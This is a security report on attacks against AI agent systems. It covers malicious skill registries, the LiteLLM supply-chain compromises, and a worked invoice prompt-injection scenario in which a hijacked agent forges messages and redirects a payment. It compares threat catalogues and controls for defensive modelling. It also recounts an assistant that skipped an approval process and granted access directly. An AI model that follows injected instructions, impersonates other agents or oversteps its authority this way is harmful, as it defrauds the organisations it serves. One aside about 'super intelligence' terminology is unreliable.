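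On 1 February 2026, the security company Koi disclosed that 341 of the 2,857 skills it had examined, about 12%, were malicious. It named the campaign ClawHavoc. A later count reached 824. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) attributes this count to Koi as an update, while *ASTELD* (2026) credits it to another company, Bitdefender, which scanned more than 10,700 skills. If *ASTELD* is right, the second count is an independent check on the first. By 5 February, the security company Antiy had attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. *SoK* gives a malicious share of 36.8%, which none of these counts supports.

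The percentages are a poor guide to a typical user's risk. A few accounts published in bulk, so the share of harmful listings may differ greatly from the share of harmful installations. Download figures are also unreliable, because the attackers inflated them, along with the ratings, to rank their skills above legitimate ones.

*ASTELD* argues that these attacks are a new class of threat because a skill can do harm through plain language alone, with no malicious code for a scanner to find. The evidence in *MalSkillBench* mostly suggests otherwise. Of 703 malicious skills collected from public ClawHub repositories, 607 described a harmless task but told the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite first. The aims, such as stealing passwords, were also familiar. *MalSkillBench* concludes that most of the sample is ordinary supply-chain abuse in a new setting, and notes that the sample reflects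 a few large campaigns.

*ASTELD* is still right that scanning a skill's files is insufficient, because they may contain only a request to install a harmful program that is downloaded separately. A few skills did work through language, including moltbookagent and publish-dist, which used their description files to redefine what the agent was.

OpenClaw later arranged for the scanning service VirusTotal to check published skills and recheck them daily. The reliability of such scans is doubtful. In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) studied three snapshots of the registry, whose number of visible skills nearly doubled in 91 days. Three scanners disagreed on 23,702 (38%) of the 61,990 skills they all covered. The scanners may define a dangerous skill differently, so this is not an error rate, but a user who relied on one scanner would often get a different result from another.

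Xiong and Zhang found that 78% of skills had no stars or comments, which suggests that few people had scrutinised them. Of the skills the researchers could read, 85% showed signs of using privileges such as access to files or credentials.

### The TeamPCP compromises of March 2026

In March 2026, attackers inserted code into trusted software. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) links the attacks to a group called TeamPCP. The attackers compromised the security scanner Trivy on 19 March, then packages on npm and another security scanner, Checkmarx KICS. They compromised LiteLLM's PyPI package on 24 March and the communications company Telnyx's package on 27 March.

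Each theft could supply credentials for the next. OpenSourceMalware's *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (2026) traces the campaign's start to a single unrevoked credential stolen from Trivy's build system. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* explains that LiteLLM's build system installed Trivy without specifying a version, and the compromised scanner sent the attackers the token that let them publish LiteLLM on PyPI. PyPI also traces the exposed token to Trivy, though in late March LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) still described the incident as suspected and under investigation.

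The two harmful versions of LiteLLM collected passwords and keys from the machines that installed them. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, put the exposure at about 40 minutes. PyPI's figure of 2 hours 32 minutes is better because PyPI quarantined the files.

In that time, people and automated systems downloaded the harmful versions more than 119,000 times, or about 780 times a minute. LiteLLM's usual rate was about 1,700 a minute, so PyPI estimates that 40–50% of installations took whatever version was newest. The download count can exceed the number of victims, because one build system may download a package many times a day. The security firm Hudson Rock later linked a stolen archive to 2,488 corporate domains, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). These organisations'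 data may have been exposed, but the figure is not a count of confirmed break-ins.

### The signed LiteLLM release of October 2026

LiteLLM strengthened its release process after March. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* reports that the company began signing its container images (ready-to-run copies of the software) and restricted publishing to an account tied to one office laptop. An attacker still used the company's own process to release a malicious version, 1.107.0, on 21 October.

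The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* summarises the company's analysis of the cause. In May, someone put a master key in a public repository. The team noticed and flagged it for revocation, but nobody revoked it. In October, the attacker used the key to take an access token from an owner of the company's GitHub account, and from there stole two engineers' tokens.

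Earlier that week, the company had relaxed the laptop rule so that any two engineers could start and approve a release. The rule was meant to require two people, but the system could check only that two accounts were used, so the attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

The malicious package received about 49,000 downloads in the 101 minutes between its upload and its quarantine by PyPI. Its code ran whenever Python started on an affected machine, even if no program used LiteLLM. The security firm Socket reported 23 million weekly downloads, so probably about a fifth of installations during that time took the newest version, compared with nearly half in March. More users may have pinned their versions after the first attack, though a weekly average is a rough basis for comparing two mornings.

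### What each safeguard proves

| Safeguard | What it proves | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | Which key or account released the file, and that the file has not changed since | Whether the file is harmless |
| Provenance record | Which source code and build process produced the file | Whether the source code is harmless |
| Component inventory | Which components the operator has recorded, and where | Whether the system has since loaded others |
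| Version pinning with a hash | That the file is the same one the operator chose before | Whether the choice was safe |
| Sandboxing | Nothing about the component, though it limits what the component can reach | Whether the component misuses the access it still has |

LiteLLM states that its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the October release. A user who checked the signature would have found it valid, because the attacker controlled the process that signed the files. Jia Tan likewise signed his xz releases with his own key. LiteLLM has since moved to keyless signing, in which the build system proves its identity for each release and stores no long-lived key that could be stolen. An attacker who takes over the build system can still produce a valid signature.

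Provenance records would have been more useful in October. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a standard for recording how a file was produced. At its higher levels, the build service signs the record and prevents individual builds from forging it. The build record for the malicious container image listed its source as "Berri-AI/litellm", but the real project is "BerriAI/litellm". A person could easily miss the extra hyphen, but a program comparing the two names would have rejected the image. The official source code for version 1.107.0 on GitHub did not contain the malware, so reading it would not have exposed the attack.

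PyPI offers attestations, which are signed statements that identify the build process behind a package release. These would help against an attack like the one in March, when the attackers published directly with a stolen token, because the harmful release would lack the usual attestation. They would not help much when the attacker uses the normal process, as in October.

Provenance checks would have caught only part of the xz attack. One piece of the back door was in the release files but not in the public source code, so comparing the two would have exposed it. A trusted maintainer had hidden the main part in test files within the public source.

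A component inventory is most useful after someone else discovers an insertion. On 24 March, a company with a complete inventory could have found every machine running the two bad versions of LiteLLM within minutes. *A Systematic Survey* proposes an inventory for agents, with a standard format and a program to validate it. An agent inventory has to cover skills, templates and tool descriptions as well as packages, and the operator has to update it when an agent loads something new. Otherwise, it would miss the fake prerequisites that ClawHub skills listed for agents to install.

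Version pinning means making a system use one exact version of a package. PyPI advises also recording a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents, because names and version numbers alone don't show whether a file has been replaced. Users who had pinned an earlier version of LiteLLM this way did not receive the March or October malware when they reinstalled the package. But pinning also keeps out later fixes, and it keeps a harmful version in place if the operator pinned one.

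A delay before accepting new releases helps with that first choice. PyPI gives three days as an example, which is much longer than the longest exposure in these PyPI attacks, 3 hours 42 minutes for Telnyx. The same delay would not have stopped the xz back door, which went unnoticed for about five weeks. A delay works against attacks that researchers detect quickly, which tend to be the conspicuous ones.

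Security scanners deserve some of the same suspicion as the components they examine. Trivy, one such scanner, ran inside build systems that held valuable credentials. Mandiant found that TeamPCP also used prompt injection against scanners built on language models, which must read the text they judge. Scanners should therefore run where they cannot reach publishing keys.

Sandboxing means running a component with restricted access to files and networks. It is the only one of these measures that limits harm from a component that has passed every check. How much it helps depends on what the component needs to work. LiteLLM has to hold keys for AI services, and the October malware searched its database for those keys. A sandbox could not have blocked access to the keys without breaking the program, but it could have blocked connections to any address other than the approved AI services.

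The tax tool needs much less. It could calculate the tax from an invoice amount, a country and a table of rates, so the company can deny it network access and keep all credentials off its server. Hidden code could still return the wrong tax, and the company would have to recalculate a sample of invoices to catch the errors.

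## A rogue agent that spoofs an identity and tampers with data

Suppose a criminal emails the purchasing company an invoice containing a hidden prompt injection. The intake agent reads the invoice, turns rogue and gets the packaging supplier's bank details changed. A week later, €8,400 the company owes that supplier goes to the criminal. The attack takes five steps, and no single STRIDE category covers all of them.

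| Step | What happens | STRIDE category |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The intake agent follows the hidden instruction | Elevation of privilege, because a stranger can now direct one of the company's agents |
| 2 | The intake agent sends the records agent a request that begins "From the orchestrator" and gives a new account number for the packaging supplier | Spoofing |
| 3 | The records agent puts the new number in the supplier register | Tampering |
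| 4 | The records agent writes in the action log that the orchestrator asked for the change | Repudiation |
| 5 | The payments agent gets the number from the records agent and pays the next invoice | None |

Some of these labels are debatable. A modeller could also call step 1 tampering, as with a harmful tool description. Elevation of privilege also fits step 3, because that step lets the intake agent change the register, which it has no permission to do.

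Step 4 counts as repudiation even though no agent has denied anything, because the finance staff could not use the log to settle a dispute. The orchestrator's own entries contain no such request, and the staff cannot tell whether it never sent one or sent one without recording it. Suspending the orchestrator would stop the company's work and leave the rogue agent running.

The company loses its money in step 5, where every check succeeds. The payments agent is genuine, it has permission to pay, and it uses the number that the records agent gave it.

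The company's data-flow diagram shows no flow between the intake agent and the records agent, because the designers meant every request to go through the orchestrator. But if the records agent accepts A2A messages from any machine on the company's network, the intake agent can still message it directly. A team that checked only the twelve flows it had drawn would miss this one. The team might find it during the spoofing check on the orchestrator, if someone asks which other programs could send messages in the orchestrator's name.

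### The same loss without spoofing

The intake agent can cause the same loss under its own name. Its job includes sending the orchestrator the account number from each invoice. It sends the criminal's number as if the packaging supplier had provided it. The orchestrator sees that the number differs from the one in the register and asks the records agent to update the register.

No agent has impersonated another, but the register still ends up with a false number and the criminal still gets €8,400. The action log now names the right sender, because the orchestrator asked for the change. But unless the entry also identifies the invoice behind the request, investigators cannot trace the number back to the intake agent. A company that had listed the first version under spoofing, and fixed it by checking who sent each message, would still be vulnerable to the second.

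The security architect Schneider (2026), in *Threat modeling agentic AI*, describes a similar chain in a customer-service system. A triage agent receives a support request with hidden instructions and passes them on until a transaction agent follows them and changes a customer's account. A supervisor agent logs the change as legitimate because every agent followed the protocol. Schneider lists identity spoofing among the threats involved, although no agent poses as another. He argues that such an attack looks compliant when a team applies STRIDE to each component, but not when the team applies it to the whole path.

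The loss can happen without an attacker. Bradshaw (2026), in *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account*, imagines a procurement agent that runs on an existing account with broad permissions. While "fixing" data, it changes suppliers' bank details, and the finance system approves the changes automatically.

### How an agent shows who it is

A name in the text of a message is the weakest evidence of identity. Any program that can send a message to the records agent can write "From the orchestrator" in it. A language model may still accept the claim, especially if the rest of the message has the usual format.

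Many systems use a shared credential instead. Suppose all four agents connect with the same API key, a long password that a program sends with each request. The key proves only that the sender has a copy of it, and the intake agent has one. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from August 2026, warns that anyone who obtains such a key can use it, and that people often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker of KloudStax adds that agents sharing one credential look identical in the logs.

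A digital signature is much better evidence. The orchestrator signs each request with a private key that no other agent holds, and the records agent checks the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature proves that someone with the orchestrator's private key signed exactly this text. The intake agent doesn't have that key, so its false request fails at step 2.

The records agent has to make this check in ordinary code before its language model reads the message, because the message could otherwise cause the model to ignore a missing signature. *Threat Modeling Google's A2A Protocol with the MAESTRO Framework* (Huang and Habler, 2025) recommends signing every A2A message and adding a time stamp. Without the time stamp, an attacker could resend a genuine old request and restore an account that the supplier had closed.

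Signatures also help with repudiation if the log stores them. Investigators can then check whether the orchestrator's key signed the request. They cannot tell whether the orchestrator was working properly at the time, because a subverted orchestrator signs with the same key.

Agents often prove their permissions with tokens, which are digital passes that another service issues. A bearer token works for anyone who presents it. NIST's post recommends tying tokens to a private key, so that a thief who copies a token cannot use it without the key. In September, NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting tokens.

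SPIFFE, a standard for identifying running programs, can give each agent its own cryptographic identity. But *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) points out that this identity shows which machine or container is running, not which model is inside or how that model behaves. The paper proposes adding a fingerprint of the model, a record of its behaviour and proof of who delegated authority to it. The fingerprint would reveal a swapped model but not a prompt injection, which leaves the model unchanged. The record of behaviour might reveal the injection, but one false request among hundreds of ordinary ones may be hard to detect.

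A delegated token shows whom an agent is acting for. Thakker recommends that an agent working for a person carry both its own identity and that person's, and be able to do only what both have permission to do. In the purchasing system, every request to change bank details could carry a token from the finance clerk who approved it. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes two existing standards that would help. OAuth Token Exchange records both identities, and Rich Authorization Requests can limit a request to one action on one resource.

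The clerk's token could therefore authorise only a change of the packaging supplier's account number to one specified number. It would prove that she had approved this change, but not that the change was legitimate, because she might have believed a forged letter or be the thief herself.

### The confused deputy

In the version without spoofing, the orchestrator uses its own authority to request a change of bank details on a criminal's behalf. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy.

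The term "confused deputy" comes from a 1988 article by Norm Hardy about a compiler. The compiler had permission to write in a system directory, where it kept statistics on its own use. The same directory held the billing records. A user who had no access to those records asked the compiler to save some output under the name of the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the file, using permission it had been given for another purpose.

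Signing messages does not solve this problem, because the deputy's signature is genuine. Hiding credentials from the agent doesn't solve it either. Some companies do this with a proxy that attaches the credentials to the agent's requests to other services, but Thakker warns that a proxy that does so for any request becomes a confused deputy itself. The SANS Institute, a security training organisation, sees the same risk in every MCP tool connection whose credentials are too broad.

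An agent can misuse its authority without any hidden instruction. Biometric Update's article describes a test of an assistant meant to file access requests. A tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day. The assistant skipped the request and tried to grant access directly. This is one anecdote from a developer, but it suggests that urgency in an ordinary message may be enough to make an agent misuse its authority.

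Tracking the origin of a request helps, because a request that began in an invoice carries only the authority of whoever sent the invoice. The origin has to travel with the request through every agent. NIST's post mentions Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development, which would carry this information along a chain of agents and narrow the authority at each step. A separate service should issue these tokens, because a subverted orchestrator could otherwise make up an origin with more authority.

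When an agent lacks the authority to act and needs a person's approval, it must not be able to approve on that person's behalf. For risky requests, Biometric Update's article suggests requiring something the agent cannot produce, such as a tap on a physical passkey.

People work around strict delegation because it is inconvenient. The Decentralized Identity Foundation, which develops identity standards, gives the example of Bob, who has permission to read Alice's file and wants to let Carol read it too. Under a simple access list, he has to ask Alice, but if she is away, he is likely to give Carol his password. A finance clerk who has to approve every small change may similarly give the orchestrator her login.

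### NIST's work on agent identity

NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, proposed a project on these problems in February 2026. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, asked how an agent could prove its authority for a specific action, how to tie that action to a person's approval, and how to keep logs that nobody can alter. They left agents from untrusted outside sources until later. The first phase would therefore be of little help to the purchasing company if its suppliers began sending invoices through their own agents.

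The centre received about 650 responses by email, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. More respondents wanted to adapt existing identity standards than to replace them. In its August post, NIST also favours building on existing standards, including OAuth and SPIFFE. The OpenID Foundation (2026), a standards body, warned NIST that people and agents expect more detailed results than the identity systems organisations have built so far can provide.

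Booth (2026) followed in October with ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* explains that each agent should have its own accountable identity, limited, temporary and revocable access, and a record of its actions that it cannot alter. Stopping a confused deputy requires four measures together: delegation, least privilege, rules kept separate from the agent's own decisions, and access decisions that always give the same answer to the same request. The fourth measure matters for the records agent because a language model that judges requests by their wording may accept a false request that it rejected earlier.

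NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet all ten principles. In November, the NCCoE page for the project, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still listed it as collecting comments. (SI stands for "super intelligence", the term US federal agencies must now use for AI.) The project plans to build and demonstrate example systems, which would be better evidence than the principles alone.

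### Attack trees

To estimate how likely the whole harm is, a team needs to combine the steps that lead to it. It can do this with an attack tree, a method the cryptographer Bruce Schneier popularised in a 1999 article. The attacker's goal is at the top, and the branches below are ways of reaching it. The attacker needs only one branch at an OR node but every branch at an AND node.

In Schneier's example, a thief who wants to open a safe can pick the lock, cut the safe open or learn the combination. These are OR branches. One way to learn the combination is to eavesdrop, which is an AND node because the thief has to both listen to the owner and get the owner to say the combination aloud.

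The security architect Christian Schneider uses attack trees for AI agents and advises teams to start with a specific goal, because a goal such as "compromise the agent" produces vague branches. He suggests writing the goal as a sentence that states who wants what and why. For the purchasing system, a fake supplier wants to replace the packaging supplier's account number with its own to receive the next payment. The company's tree has three parts joined by AND, and the first part is an OR node. The tree's yearly probabilities are invented.

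- Something subverts the agent system:
  - a prompt injection (0.10), or
  - a planted tool (0.02), or
  - a human insider (0.01).
- The records agent accepts the false request (0.5).
- Nobody notices the new account number before the payment (0.4).

If the causes are independent, so that one does not make another more or less likely, the probability that at least one occurs is one minus the probability that none does:

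1 − (0.90 × 0.98 × 0.99) = 0.127

At an AND node with independent steps, the probabilities multiply:

0.127 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.025

The company therefore has about a 2.5% chance of losing a payment this way each year. If signed messages reduce the chance of acceptance from 0.5 to 0.05, the annual chance of loss falls to about 0.25%, so signing appears to make the company ten times safer.

### When the planted tool can sign

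The calculation assumes that the chance of acceptance is the same whatever subverted the system, which may be wrong. For example, if the planted tool is a package for calculating due dates that the orchestrator loads into its own process, the package's code can sign requests with the orchestrator's private key. The records agent then accepts these requests every time because their signatures are valid.

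The company now needs conditional probabilities. The probability of B given A, written P(B | A), is how likely B is once A has happened. For any two events,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

Multiplying the plain probabilities of A and B is correct only if B is equally likely with or without A. Here, acceptance depends on the cause, so the company has to calculate each branch separately and add the results. Adding them assumes that no more than one cause occurs in a year. This assumption makes little difference when the probabilities are small. Here, the three causes add up to 0.130 instead of 0.127.

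| Cause | Probability of cause | Acceptance without signing | Yearly loss without signing | Acceptance with signing | Yearly loss with signing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 0.10 | 0.5 | 2.0% | 0.05 | 0.20% |
| Planted tool | 0.02 | 1 | 0.8% | 1 | 0.80% |
| Human insider | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.2% | 0.05 | 0.02% |
| Total | 0.13 | | 3.0% | | 1.02% |

"Yearly loss" means the probability that the company loses a payment, which takes into account the 0.4 chance that nobody notices. Signing reduces it from 3.0% to about 1.0%, a threefold reduction rather than a tenfold one. The planted tool accounts for about a quarter of the risk before signing and nearly four-fifths afterwards.

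Other steps may also depend on the cause. If the orchestrator also sends staff the daily list of changed accounts, the planted tool can leave its own change off the list. If this raises the chance that nobody notices from 0.4 to 0.8 on that branch, the total is 3.8% without signing and 1.8% with it, so signing only about halves the risk. Signing would help even less if an administrator had access to the orchestrator's key.

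Once the company signs messages, a criminal can also switch to the version of the attack without spoofing, in which the intake agent uses its own name and the orchestrator makes the request. If the orchestrator passes on half of these requests and the records agent accepts them, the injection branch returns to 2.0%. If the insider branch also returns to its earlier value, the total is 3.0% again. The value of 0.05 is therefore right only if it covers every way of getting the false number accepted.

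A threat list sorted by STRIDE category hides these connections. It might have separate entries for a false message from the orchestrator, a change to the supplier register and a misleading log. The team could address the first by adding signatures, the second by letting only the records agent write to the register, and the third by storing the signatures in the log. The planted tool defeats all three measures, but no entry lists it as a common cause.

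Listing spoofing and tampering as separate entries also leads to arithmetic errors. Without signing, the records agent has a 7.5% chance per year of accepting a false request. Accepting the request puts a false number in the register, so the probability of both events is also 7.5%. A team that treated them as independent and multiplied their probabilities would get about 0.6%. Adding the probabilities would count the same event twice and give 15%.

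Huang and Habler's analysis of A2A has separate entries for agent impersonation, message injection and altered logs, each with its own risk rating and defences. They recommend signatures against both impersonation and message injection, so a stolen or misused key would defeat both defences at once, but a reader would have to compare the entries to see this. In their introduction, they ask about attacks that cross from one layer of a system to another, but they do not rate the combined risk in their list.

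### Where the probabilities could come from

The company could estimate the yearly chance of a successful injection from the number of attempts and their success rate. With 105 independent attempts a year and a success rate of one in a thousand, the chance of at least one success is 10%. If attackers try twice as often, the chance rises to 19%. The company can measure the success rate with security tests, but it can only estimate the number of attempts, using mail records and experience elsewhere.

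The company could estimate how often the records agent accepts false requests by sending some to a copy of it. If the copy accepted 10 out of 20, the best estimate would be 50%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 27% to 73%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 5%, the company would need about 60 tests with no acceptances. A real attacker would keep looking for wording that works, so even a low measured rate might understate the risk.

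Repeated tests reveal less once signing is in place, because code that checks signatures returns the same result every time. The remaining 0.05 is mostly doubt about the set-up. Somebody may have stolen the key, or an agent may still accept unsigned messages in an older format. Huang and Habler list the second weakness as a downgrade attack, in which the attacker forces agents to use a less secure version of the protocol. The company would learn more by looking for such faults than by sending the same false message a thousand times.

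As a rough comparison, *Beyond Single-Model Injection* reports a 91% reduction in tests of signing and source tracking together, close to the 90% assumed here for signing alone.

Schneider's *Every Component Passed Review* gives figures for two other defences, a filter that blocks about 85% of injections and a guardrail on the agent's goal that blocks about 70%. It cites no source for them, so they are best read as illustrations. The combined protection again depends on whether the defences fail independently. If they do, 4.5% of injections get past both (0.15 × 0.30), but if every injection that gets past the filter also gets past the guardrail, 15% do, the same as with the filter alone.

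Planted tools and dishonest insiders are too rare for a company to estimate their likelihood well from its own records. An expert might only be able to put the yearly chance of a planted tool between 0.5% and 5%. At the low end, signing would cut the chance of a loss by a factor of almost six, to 0.4%. At the high end, it would cut the chance by a factor of less than two, to 2.2%. Reporting this range is more honest than reporting a single figure. The range also shows that the company should find out more about the tools inside its orchestrator before it refines any other number.

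### Why DREAD and CVSS handle chains badly

Teams without probability estimates often use scores instead. In DREAD, a team rates a threat from 1 to 10 on damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability, then adds the ratings. Suppose a team gives the false request 8, 9, 6, 3 and 4, for a total of 30 out of 50. Signing makes the attack much harder, so the team lowers exploitability from 6 to 1. The total falls by one-sixth, to 25, although the estimated chance of a loss has fallen by two-thirds.

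DREAD adds its ratings together, which is the wrong way to score an attack that depends on a chain of steps. If one necessary step becomes impossible, the whole attack fails, but the DREAD total barely changes. The total also stays the same whether or not the planted tool can sign, unless the rater happens to consider that.

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) has a different problem because it rates flaws individually, on a scale from 0 to 10. Under version 3.1, the records agent's failure to check senders might score 6.5, a medium score, because an attacker with low privileges can exploit it over the network and alter important data. The log's failure to identify the real sender might score 4.3, which is also medium. The orchestrator's practice of forwarding new account numbers may receive no score because it is a design decision, yet that practice alone makes the attack possible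 without spoofing.

Adding these scores would give 10.8, which is above the maximum and meaningless. The CVSS user guide lets analysts score a chain by combining how easily an attacker can exploit one flaw with the damage that another allows. This is better than adding the scores, but the result still measures severity rather than probability, so it leaves out the chance that a clerk notices the new account in time. CVSS remains useful for deciding which software flaws to repair first.

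### Controls that cut several branches

Schneider recommends recalculating an attack tree with each control switched on and off to find the one that weakens the most paths for the least effort. The table shows the results for three controls, using the figures for the case where the planted tool can sign. The results assume that isolating the tool from the orchestrator's key makes its requests no more convincing than anyone else's, and that phoning suppliers about new accounts reduces the chance that nobody notices from 0.4 to 0.1.

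| Controls | Chance of a loss each year |
|---|---|
| None | 3.0% |
| Isolate the tool | 2.6% |
| Sign messages | 1.0% |
| Phone suppliers | 0.75% |
| Sign messages and isolate the tool | 0.26% |
| Sign messages and phone suppliers | 0.26% |
| All three | 0.07% |

Isolation looks almost worthless by itself because the tool does not need the key when messages are unsigned. After the company starts signing messages, isolation cuts the remaining risk by about three-quarters. A team that assessed each control on its own would rank isolation last and might never adopt it.

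Phoning suppliers is the best single control because it reduces the risk on all three branches, with or without spoofing. The check has to be independent of the agents. If staff use the phone number on the invoice, they will reach the criminal. If they rely on the orchestrator to identify new accounts, a planted tool can hide one. The company could instead ask its bank to hold the first payment to any new account until two employees release it through the bank's own website. Requiring two people also protects against a dishonest clerk.

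NIST's August post warns that people who receive too many approval requests start approving them without reading. Schneider suggests increasing scrutiny when staff approve more than 95% of requests. That threshold would raise many false alarms here. If one in a thousand changes of bank details is fraudulent, a clerk who makes no mistakes approves 99.9% of them. The company would learn more by occasionally inserting a false request to see whether staff catch it. Suppliers rarely change banks, so the phone calls should take little time.

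Requiring a clerk's token for each change of account would also stop the intake agent and the planted tool from changing the register by themselves, whichever identity they used. The control is weaker against the insider, who may be the clerk who issues the token.

The table omits better logging because it does not prevent the first loss, but logging helps staff respond. If each log entry includes the sender's signature and the invoice behind the request, staff can trace the false number to the intake agent within minutes, suspend that agent and ask the bank to recall the €8,400 before the criminal withdraws it.

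## How threat catalogues for AI agents place these harms

A company can check its system against a threat catalogue, a published list of named threats, rather than work out every threat itself. Several organisations have written catalogues for AI agents. Four cases from the purchasing system help to compare these catalogues: a payments agent that goes rogue, a finance clerk who approves a false invoice, a tax tool with hidden code, and the €8,400 fraud, in which the intake agent forges a message and a false account number enters the supplier register.

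### OWASP's list of 17 threats

OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), the taxonomy with separate entries for rogue and misaligned agents, numbers its threats T1 to T17. To find the relevant ones, a team answers six questions about whether the agent chooses its own steps, relies on stored memory, uses tools, depends on authentication, needs people to do its job, and works with other agents. Each "yes" leads to a group of threats, so a simple assistant gets a short list. For the purchasing system, all six answers are "yes", so its modellers have to consider every group.

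Rogue agents have their own entry, T13, but they also appear under others. OWASP puts the shadow agent with legitimate credentials under privilege compromise (T3), and a rogue agent that imitates a trusted agent's behaviour under identity spoofing (T9). In the first scenario under T13, a rogue agent poses as the payment-approval agent and inserts fraudulent transactions, so the scenario would have fit just as well under T9.

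The €8,400 fraud falls under at least five entries. The hidden instruction in the invoice is goal manipulation (T6), the forged sender is identity spoofing (T9), and the false request is communication poisoning (T12). The misleading log entry is repudiation (T8), and the intake agent is a rogue agent (T13).

OWASP puts its closest example under a different entry, human manipulation (T15), because the attack works through an employee's trust in an AI assistant. A hidden prompt makes the office assistant replace a supplier's bank details with an attacker's, and the employee sends the money. The fraud against the purchasing company would also fit T15 if a clerk made its payments instead of an agent, even though the criminal, the false account and the loss would be the same.

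The tax tool's hidden code belongs under supply-chain compromise (T17), which covers models, libraries, tools and build environments. However, a misleading tool description in a shared registry is one of OWASP's examples of protocol abuse (T16), so the tool's code and its description could fall under different entries. An earlier passage in the same document, probably left over from a previous version, says OWASP left out a supply-chain threat because its list for language-model applications already has one.

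None of the 17 threats is about insiders. "Human Attacks on Multi-Agent Systems" (T14) covers people who exploit the way agents delegate to and trust each other, but it does not distinguish employees from outsiders. The catalogue lists an agent that trades shares illegally on confidential merger plans under misaligned behaviour (T7), without linking this to employees who might do the same.

Part of this gap is deliberate. OWASP leaves out threats unrelated to agents and refers readers to its other guides, so a clerk who copies a price list is outside its scope. That exclusion doesn't apply to an administrator who rewrites the agents' instructions to steal, because her theft depends on the agents.

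The overlaps matter when a team looks for defences, because OWASP divides its recommended defences among six playbooks. The rogue-agent playbook recommends isolating the agent, its messages and its memory, and watching for its return under another identity. The advice to make agents' credentials expire quickly is in the identity-spoofing playbook, so a team that classified the €8,400 fraud only as a rogue-agent case might miss it.

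OWASP's *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025) applies the same taxonomy to multi-agent systems. It combines the taxonomy with MAESTRO, a framework that sorts threats by the part of the system they affect.

### MAESTRO's seven layers

Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, presented MAESTRO, which stands for Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome. It divides an agent system into seven layers:

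1. foundation models, which supply the basic AI capabilities
2. data operations, including databases and the documents that agents look up
3. agent frameworks, the toolkits from which developers build agents
4. deployment and infrastructure, the machines and services on which agents run
5. evaluation and observability, which covers testing, monitoring and logs
6. security and compliance, which cuts across all the other layers
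7. the agent ecosystem, where agents meet users and one another.

Huang considers STRIDE a good starting point but thinks it neglects agents' unpredictable decisions and the interactions between agents. MAESTRO's layers help a team decide where to look for threats and which specialists to ask. They also help the team find threats to the defences themselves, such as an attacker taking over a security agent or feeding false data to a monitoring system.

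The layers do not separate the four cases. In the agent ecosystem layer, Huang defines "compromised agents" as malicious agents that get in by posing as legitimate services, so an impostor fits both that entry and the next one, agent impersonation. Huang lists supply-chain attacks, such as the hidden code in the tax tool, under agent frameworks, but puts harmful container images under infrastructure and manipulated agent registries under the agent ecosystem. The malicious LiteLLM release of October 2026 came as both a package and a container image, so it would need entries in two layers.

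MAESTRO also lists cross-layer threats, in which trouble in one layer spreads to others. Supply-chain attacks appear again here, along with misaligned goals that spread from agent to agent. The €8,400 fraud is also cross-layer, because the forged sender belongs to layer 7, the false register entry to layer 2 and the misleading log to layer 5. The label correctly implies that no single layer's defences will be enough, but the team still has to write out the steps to see how they depend on each other.

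There is no separate layer for insiders. The clerk's false approval could fall under the ecosystem layer, because that is where she deals with the agents, or under the compliance layer, because she broke the company's rules.

### MITRE ATLAS and Microsoft's failure modes

MITRE ATLAS is the counterpart of ATT&CK for attacks on AI systems, and groups techniques by the attacker's goal. As in ATT&CK, supply-chain compromise comes under initial access, and the clerk's attack starts at a later stage.

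ATLAS handles the €8,400 fraud well because it is designed to describe attacks that use several techniques. The hidden prompt, the misuse of the agents and the financial loss can each have an entry, and analysts don't have to pick one as the "real" category. ATLAS is much less suited to an agent that goes wrong by itself, because nobody is carrying out an attack.

Microsoft's taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems, first published in April 2025, separates security failures from safety failures. Within each group, it distinguishes failures that are new with agents from older ones that agents make more serious. It has separate entries for taking over an existing agent, adding a malicious agent and impersonating an agent. It places harmful tools under compromised or malicious functions.

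If a payments agent sends money to the wrong account, the incident could therefore be a security failure if an attacker caused it, or a safety failure if the agent misread its instructions. The team has to know the cause before it can classify the incident, a difficulty that a behavioural definition of a rogue agent avoids.

The catalogues also draw on one another. Sotiropoulos and colleagues note that Microsoft's taxonomy refers to OWASP's threat list, and OWASP recommends considering MAESTRO. Agreement between the catalogues is therefore weaker evidence for a category than agreement between teams that worked independently.

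### OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications

OWASP (2025) published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025, and that edition was still current a year later. OWASP developed the list with more than 100 experts as a selection of the most critical risks, numbered ASI01 to ASI10.

The planted tax tool comes under agentic supply-chain vulnerabilities (ASI04), and the rogue payments agent under rogue agents (ASI10). The fraud begins with goal hijacking (ASI01), when the intake agent follows the invoice's hidden instruction. The forged message comes under insecure communication between agents (ASI07).

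In the version without spoofing, the orchestrator uses its own authority to make the criminal's request. This fits identity and privilege abuse (ASI03). Sotiropoulos gives a similar example in which a coding assistant's access token leaks to an agent with fewer privileges. An attacker then asks that agent to make a private code repository public, and it uses the token to do so.

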